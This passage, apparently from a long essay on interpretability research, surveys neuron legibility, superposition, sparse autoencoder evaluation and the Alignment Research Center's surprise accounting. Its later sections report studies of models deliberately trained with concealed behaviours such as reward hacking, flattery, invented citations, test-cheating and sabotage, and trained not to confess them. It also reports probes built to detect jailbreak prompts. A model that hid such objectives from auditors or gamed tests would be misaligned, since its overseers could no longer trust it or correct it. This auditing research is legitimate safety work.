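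The range of sizes is the better test. Early layers detect features like curves, which appear in nearly every picture, and the toy models gave no reason to expect superposition for features that common. Particular kinds of car are rare, so superposition had a fair chance to appear in the features that detect them.

### Recursive generalisation and the audit of Qwen

Cammarata offers an alternative explanation for mixed neurons, which he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron develops new responses from the ones it already has. One neuron in a language model started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well have called it polysemantic.

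This explanation needs care, because a long enough chain of associations can connect anything to anything. Leiphone illustrates the idea with an imaginary neuron that starts by responding to rapeseed flowers and comes to respond to dogs and broccoli, by way of yellow things, round things and things found in fields. If such chains are allowed, you can't tell from the finished neuron's responses whether it grew by recursive generalisation or combined things arbitrarily. You can check the training history to see whether each new response grew out of an earlier one. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

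Cammarata's most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this model can have a strongly positive or negative activation, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. His team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

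These figures depend heavily on how one counts. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. It also matters how closely related two things must be to count as one function, and whether one includes weak activations. For example, the model has a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges all this and warns against taking the exact number seriously. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects a different measure as well as new models and better tools.

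His colleagues published more systematic tests nearly four weeks later in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. When they switched off the 92.2% of those neurons with the weakest activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of what a neuron contributes comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

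Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. Using a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This was an easy test, because the comparison was with random text, most of which has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. A stricter test ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

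### What a neuron adds to the output

Arora, Wu and colleagues had independently reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), they reported that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) questioned the usual way of judging neurons. Researchers had mostly studied which texts activate a neuron, and the paper also considered what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the model has to name either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper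 or the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

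Their 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The "John" neuron has a single effect, but an explanation of the model's answer must also include why the neuron became active, and the reasons in the two cases are quite different. Both findings indicate that arbitrary mixtures, the part of the superposition account that made neurons seem hopeless to interpret, are uncommon.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work in a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples but better than keyword search, and they needed no training. They steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods the researchers tested, which are meant to delete dangerous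 knowledge from a model, seem to hide it instead.

None of this rules out superposition elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that a method for splitting a model's weights into separate components found fewer active components in the blocks of neurons than there were neurons. If she is right, researchers applied a sound idea to the wrong part of the network. Some of the work on sparse autoencoders would still be useful, since researchers have often applied them to the residual stream, where Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

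### What legible neurons leave unexplained

Cammarata's essay drew much praise and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three critics. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on the modular addition networks, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he also thinks the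 essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Calling the audit "little more than a hunch" was fair in October, but is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have published their tests. The other criticisms have held up better. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because labelling a neuron is only a small part of explaining what a model does with it.

The gap can be large. In the card-shuffling networks, Stander and colleagues' description fitted nearly every neuron, yet the proof that Wu and colleagues built on it gave no guarantee about the network's accuracy. Those networks had only one layer of neurons, and a language model has many. If a language model misleads a user, you may not be able to tell why from a list of the active neurons, even if each is labelled accurately. Cammarata accepts that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

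The number of neurons involved also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in their loss within 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire study. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, although the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The Goodfire model needed only 7.8%, so it may have been a favourable choice. Each neuron may be easy to read, but a person trying to follow one prediction in a larger model has many more of them to read.

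### The cost of a premature theory

Sharkey interprets this history using Thomas Kuhn's account of science. Scientists who share a paradigm (a set of concepts, methods and standards) spend most of their time solving puzzles within it. Puzzles they can't solve pile up until there is a crisis and a new paradigm takes over. Contrary to Beckmann and Queloz, Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, because it inherited one from neuroscience. Neuroscientists already had the ideas of distributed representation and of neurons with mixed responses.

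Within that paradigm he sees two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, showing that a network had interpretable structure was a contribution in itself. Polysemantic neurons brought that wave to a crisis. *Toy Models of Superposition* started the second wave, in which researchers looked for features with sparse autoencoders. By 2025 that wave was also in crisis, because researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature and the autoencoders gave mixed results on practical tasks. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has since moved away from trying to decompose networks completely.

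Sharkey hopes for a third wave based on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any input. He admits the methods aren't yet robust enough to show that the approach solves the problems in practice.

Sharkey, writing before Cammarata's essay, treats the first crisis as largely resolved by superposition. If Cammarata is right, much of that crisis came from weak tools and a badly designed image model, and the theory made this harder to notice. Once superposition had explained why neurons were unreadable, a score of 0 out of 14 looked like confirmation, and researchers had little reason to go back and check the cat-and-car neuron. *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote, included an early form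 of recursive generalisation in a subsection, but he says that people forgot about it. Meanwhile researchers put a great deal of effort into fixing faults in sparse autoencoders that often came from the tool and not from the networks they wanted to understand.

It is much harder to say what researchers would have done without the theory. The first wave, when they documented interesting neurons one at a time, gives some idea. According to *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, Kuhn thought that researchers without a paradigm gather facts more or less at random, and that a paradigm is valuable because it makes people study the same things systematically. Sharkey says the field made little visible progress on polysemantic neurons before 2022. Some researchers kept working on neurons throughout the second wave, but they didn't have the AI agents that Goodfire used to run experiments on neurons and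 describe them. Even if nobody had proposed superposition, a convincing audit of a large language model would probably have had to wait for such agents.

*mech interp lacks good paradigms* also gives a good example of how a missing concept can make something orderly look like a jumble. Someone studies a physical quantity that rises when a system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. Without the concept of entropy, they might conclude that the quantity is polysemantic. Theory would help that person a great deal, but the concept missing for neuron 4e:55 was "V-shaped", which researchers could have found with better pictures.

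Superposition was also specific enough for someone to show where it failed. It implied that later neurons should recover the car feature from the dog neurons, and that smaller networks should mix more unrelated things. Cammarata could test both predictions, but researchers had relied on the theory for years before anyone did. The first test required only a closer look at the neurons downstream of one circuit that *Zoom In* had already published, without a new theory or an agreed definition of a feature.

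## Sparse autoencoders judged by reconstruction and then by tasks

If the superposition hypothesis is right about some part of a network, researchers still have to find the overlapping directions. From 2023 the field's main tool for this was the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of items meant to be those directions. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the dictionary against, so researchers have had to judge it by how well it reconstructs activations, whether its items look meaningful, how well it does on practical tasks, and whether it helps people find a secret planted in a model.

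### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation $x$, such as the residual stream at one token, and computes a much longer list of strengths $z$, one for each dictionary item. Most of the strengths are zero. It then adds up the dictionary's directions in those strengths to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

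Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary item. Training adjusts all these weights to lower the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active items, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses.

Suppose an activation is just two numbers, (3, 4.2), and the dictionary has three items: A is the direction (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.6, 0.8). Here are three ways to rewrite the activation:

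| Rewritten as | Reconstruction | Squared error | Total strength | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A + 4.2 B | (3, 4.2) | 0 | 7.2 | 7.20 | 0.72 |
| 5 C | (3, 4) | 0.04 | 5 | 5.04 | 0.54 |
| 5 C + 0.2 B | (3, 4.2) | 0 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0.52 |

C alone is the best of the three under the heavier penalty, but adding a little of B improves on it under the lighter one. If C stood for "Texas" and B for "cattle", the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ would determine whether cattle appear in the explanation.

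Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 items for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. They let between 80 and 320 items be active at a time. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active items. TopK, for example, keeps only the $k$ strongest. In every design the items start without names, and researchers label them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

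### Reconstruction error at a given sparsity

Researchers usually compare two dictionaries at the same average number of active items and see which has the smaller reconstruction error. They often report explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and its new designs reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity. But the team found this improvement hard to interpret. Eliminating the error would have been a wonderful result but seemed very unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team advised researchers to put much less effort into improving the trade-off between error and sparsity.

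In one of their own experiments, the dictionary with the larger reconstruction error was arguably the better one. Limiting the average number of active items doesn't limit how often any particular item is active, and some dictionaries had items that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often made no sense. When the team changed the penalty to discourage such items, reconstruction got slightly worse, but the dictionary's items were at least as easy to interpret when the researchers weighted them by how often they were active.

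Korznikov and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They built each 100-dimensional activation by adding about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, and gave each autoencoder a dictionary of the same size as that set. When every direction was equally common, three of the four designs they tried explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (3 of the 3,200 in one case). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

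They then made some directions much rarer than others, as seems to happen in real models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%. Nearly all the directions found were common ones.

A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced them. The artificial features occurred independently, which is unrealistic, and TopK's success on the easier data shows that dictionaries don't have to fail like this. But the loss of rare features is worrying, because a feature connected with dangerous behaviour may well be rare. A large reconstruction error is more informative than a small one, since information the autoencoder discards can't appear in any explanation based on its dictionary.

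### Meaningful features from random networks

Early dictionaries had items for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and these items seem too orderly to be accidents. Researchers now score items automatically, much as Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons. An item gets a high interpretability score if a language model's description of it lets a model predict which other texts, or which words in them, activate it.

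An average of these scores can mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine a huge dictionary that would have an excellent average score because nearly every item detects one particular pair of words, even though a few unintelligible items do the rest of the reconstruction.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score requires a model that has learned anything. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size. Some versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. As a further control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. They trained autoencoders on all the versions and scored 100 items from each autoencoder.

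In the largest model, items from the random networks scored about as well as items from the trained network, while the control was close to chance. A network with random weights has learned nothing about law or biology, but it treats repeated tokens consistently, and an item that is active only on "the" is easy to describe.

The dictionaries did differ in a way the score didn't measure. At every layer, items from random networks tended to be active on one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, items in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and earlier researchers had found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random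 ones.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the model. In one version, the dictionary directions could move during training but had to stay fairly close to their random starting points. Its features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. In another test, researchers replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The constrained version scored 0.73 on this test and the ordinary autoencoder 0.72.

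This is less damning than it sounds, because directions kept "fairly close" to their starting points could still change a lot during training. They needed a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to its starting point, and in 2,304 dimensions almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to it. Learning the directions did help. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed them completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and in another the score on the Paris test fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6.

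Learning the directions made no difference, though, when the test used only the single feature that best identified a topic or sentiment. At one setting, learned directions and fixed random ones both gave an accuracy of 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

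*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same trouble, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should report how much the explanation changes with the data and the settings, and compare it with what the same method finds where there is nothing to find, much as a clinical trial compares a drug with a placebo.

The simplest such comparison uses random networks. A researcher applies the method to the real network and to $B$ copies with random weights. If $r$ of the copies score at least as well as the real network, then

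$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.0099, which would mean that no copy did as well as the real network.

Some ordinary probes did badly on this test. Probes that read whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model, beat guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places passed in the final layers of a small Pythia model, but the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% was still readable after the embeddings had gone through random layers.

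A probe that fails this test may still be detecting real information. Parts of speech are largely readable from the tokens, and random layers don't destroy that information. The comparison measures what the trained layers add. Finding out when a model learned something would require comparing it with partly trained versions.

Comparisons with random networks also can't help a researcher choose between several explanations that all fit. Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, which both copy an input of 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if either part is 1. A alone gives the right output, and so does B alone. A researcher who checks only the outputs and prefers small circuits will pick one of these over the full circuit, which is correct. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, because the real system then outputs 1 and that circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead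 rules out the circuit with only A.

Here, asking another question worked better than preferring the simpler answer, which is a problem for anyone who relies on simplicity to choose between explanations. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

### Probes for harmful intent, tested on new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues wanted to test dictionaries on a task that people outside interpretability would care about, so they chose detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. Many of these prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to bypass a model's safety training.

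They expected probes built on dictionaries to do better than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful dictionary items should be less likely to do this.

The probes were trained on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak. They were tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

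The linear probe distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the new ones. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

No single dictionary item fit the training prompts well. A probe using about 20 items did, and it also worked on other prompts of the same kind. But it did distinctly worse than a probe on the original activations when tested on new datasets and jailbreaks, where the researchers had expected it to do better. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder had evidently discarded something useful, because even a probe on its whole reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than the probe on the original activations, or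 0.039 lower after the extra training.

It's hard to tell why the dictionaries did worse than the linear probe. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The autoencoder may have missed the relevant concepts or merged them. It may also have learned the accidental patterns as clearly as the real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few items would not favor the real ones. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether even an ideal dictionary should have beaten the linear probe. Their result is therefore good evidence against using these dictionaries for this task, but much weaker evidence about whether the items match anything in the model.

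The team did find the dictionaries useful for checking data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the dictionary items that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the dictionaries contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, even though the probe outperformed them.

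Simpler tools might have caught these problems too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that simple baselines found similar spurious patterns. Sparse autoencoders did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, two of the researchers, Subhash and Josh, add that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

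The DeepMind team would not have changed its priorities on the strength of its own experiment alone, but other groups had also found that dictionaries did poorly at probing, steering models and making them forget things. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, but kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

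In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues defend that kind of use, arguing that dictionaries may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. This fits the DeepMind results well. The team could train a linear probe for harmful intent because it knew what to look for and had labelled examples, but nobody had thought to train a probe for question marks.

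### Finding a secret that somebody has planted

Safety researchers often don't know what to look for, so a dictionary should be most valuable to them for discovery. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this kind of discovery with an auditing game. They trained a model to have an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded.

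People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further checks.

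Interpretability tools were key to winning the game, but so was a tool for searching the training data. Finding the answer in the training data doesn't explain anything about the model's internals, so we can't credit the wins to interpretability alone. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, which may have inflated their success.

One model with one hidden behaviour is also too little to support general conclusions about tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. Before that training, models that had learned from documents confessed about half the time.

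An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and at the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another language model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text rather than in its usual role as an assistant. The two next-best tools also used a second model to generate prompts, and none of the three used the target's internals.

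Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit for any type of model. The agent received a list of the dictionary items that were most active on 50 general prompts, after a filter had removed those that seemed incoherent. The one exception was a version of a model that was sceptical about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary, whose active items concerned regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with another interpretability tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

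In other cases the dictionary gave the agent a good clue, but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The active dictionary items included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". An audit therefore tests a tool together with the investigator using it. The investigator here was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might do more with the same clues.

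The models may also be unrepresentative. Those trained on documents were much easier to audit, and on models trained more effectively not to confess, interpretability tools made the agent slightly worse at auditing on average. Nobody knows which kind of model most resembles one that developed a dangerous goal on its own.

Every model in AuditBench also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark could not test whether an agent with ten guesses would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This design is better, but it covered only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour.

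Even a successful audit doesn't show that the dictionary items about regulation cause the model's scepticism. A small reconstruction error means the dictionary as a whole has kept most of what is in the activations. If the items have accurate descriptions, you know which texts activate them, and a comparison with random networks can show whether that depends on training. The audit showed that the items could lead an investigator to the right behaviour, but the scepticism might come from other activations. To find out, somebody would have to suppress those items and see whether the model's answers about regulation changed.

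## Defining explanation mathematically before searching for one

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders first and argued afterwards about how to score them. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, instead wants to define a good explanation mathematically before developing an algorithm to find explanations that meet the definition.

The Alignment Research Center supported the work on compact proofs, but its researchers think worst-case guarantees are too strict for large networks. The Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that detects curves and passes its signal to a second curve detector. To prove anything about the second neuron, you would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Circuit researchers assume there is no such neuron until somebody finds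 one.

Mathematicians reason like this too. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but it's a sensible guess, because nobody knows of any reason zeros would be more or less common than other digits.

### Estimates that wait for structure

A heuristic argument turns this habit into a method. It treats quantities as random and independent by default, and revises its estimate when somebody points out structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. A random digit averages 4.5, so the default estimate for the twenty digits is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If somebody works out that the first digit is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate is the true total,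 78.

Any of the earlier estimates can be wrong, so their usefulness depends on how hard people have looked for structure. The Center tried the approach on the small networks that pick the largest of several numbers, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the minimums guaranteed by the compact proofs.

### Counting surprise in bits

To compare explanations, the Center asks how surprising a network's behaviour still is once you accept the explanation. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a coin landing heads is worth one bit. An explanation's score, where lower is better, is

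$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise left over}.$$

The first term counts the things that had to "just work out" for the explanation to hold.

The Center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs go through a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. If each output were a coin toss, getting TRUE every time would be 256 bits of surprise.

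You might first notice that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE if either half does. This costs one bit, since it could have been an AND. If each half is TRUE half the time and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the final output is TRUE with probability

$$\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{\rho}{4}.$$

By default the halves are independent, so $\rho = 0$ and the probability is 3/4. That leaves $256 \times \log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits.

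Next, you might compare the NOT gates in the two halves. In the first layer they always differ, and after that they always match. Checking this takes 15 comparisons, at one bit each. It lowers $\rho$ to −0.125, which raises the probability only to 0.78. Finally, you might notice that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This takes seven more bits and completes the explanation, because it shows that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so $\rho = -1$ and the output must be TRUE.

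| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Someone who stopped at the third row would have a true, detailed description that was hardly better than "the final gate is an OR". Researchers who have worked out part of a large circuit may often be in this position without knowing it.

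Under surprise accounting, a table of capitals is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total. The score resembles Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for hard-to-vary explanations, which trades accuracy against complexity, but surprise accounting measures both in the same units. It still requires some judgement, because the OR gate adds one bit only if you assume that AND and OR were equally likely.

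### Ten parameters, then 432

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies this approach to very small trained networks. It treats an explanation as an estimate of how well the network does its task, deduced from the network's structure. A researcher fully understands the network when the estimate's total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the weights, at which point there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

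The networks take a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. The smallest network has ten parameters and takes two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The network divides the plane of possible inputs into six regions. In each region, it multiplies the two numbers by slightly different weights and compares the results. In four regions, knowing which weight is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the weights agree to about one part in 2,048, and the mismatch accounts for the errors.

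The researchers used 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the network's parameters, 4 for the first four regions and 22 for the two near-matches. The total, 40 bits, plausibly equals the optimisation that training applied. They think they also more or less understand the next network, which has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time.

The researchers don't understand the 432-parameter network, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. These track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. This helps because the second-largest number is the largest that remains when the top number is removed. Using the same idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons have denser connections,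 and the researchers couldn't match them to anything in the handmade network. They also couldn't use what they knew to estimate the 95.3% accuracy well.

Many papers would present those five neurons as a successful circuit analysis. The Center presents the network as an unsolved problem, which is accurate if the goal is to explain the whole network. A language model can easily do this task, so anyone who hopes to understand language models completely should be able to explain these networks first.

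### Competing with random sampling

Full understanding is so hard that the Center now mostly pursues an easier goal, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on $N$ random inputs and take the average. The squared error is then typically the variance of the output divided by $N$. The Center conjectures that an algorithm can always do at least as well by reasoning from the weights. In its simplest form, this *matching sampling principle* holds that for any network $M$ there is an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than the list of weights $\theta$, and an estimator $G$ such that

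$$\big(G(\theta, \pi) - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\big)^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]}{N},$$

where $G$ takes no longer than about $N$ runs of the network. As it stands, $\pi$ could just state the answer. The Center's full version prevents this by giving the network a second input, which varies, and requiring good estimates on average across its values.

Reasoning can beat sampling for a single neuron. Suppose the neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. We can calculate that its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 samples to get the typical error down to 0.001.

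The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word the Center hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, the default estimate is that it outputs 0, and it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs you try. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred cases out of about a million and keep the default of 0 for the rest, because it hasn't deduced that they behave the same way. Its answer would be about 0.0001, which looks absurd if the network always outputs 1. The Center replies that a short explanation must then exist and that the estimator should have received it, but this is close to assuming the conjecture.

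*Low probability estimation*, a talk by the Center's Jacob Hilton, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, with a direct practical use in catching rare failures. A detector might check an AI model's outputs and flag catastrophic ones. Developers would want to know how often it would go off, and to train the model so that it goes off less. If a catastrophe happens once in $10^{18}$ runs, they would need about $10^{18}$ samples to see one. But they might learn from the model's internals that the detector goes off only when three independent conditions hold at once. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of all three is $10^{-18}$, and they can estimate this from about three million samples.

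In this example, the developers know the conditions are independent. If they had only assumed independence by default, and the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million and their estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. This is the main danger of using heuristic arguments for safety, because an overlooked connection may be what makes a catastrophe possible.

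### Beating sampling on random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved the goal for one kind of network. Its layers of neurons have random weights, before any training, and its inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve.

The method tracks cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second covers variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer in turn, through to the output, without ever running the network on an input. Tracking higher cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

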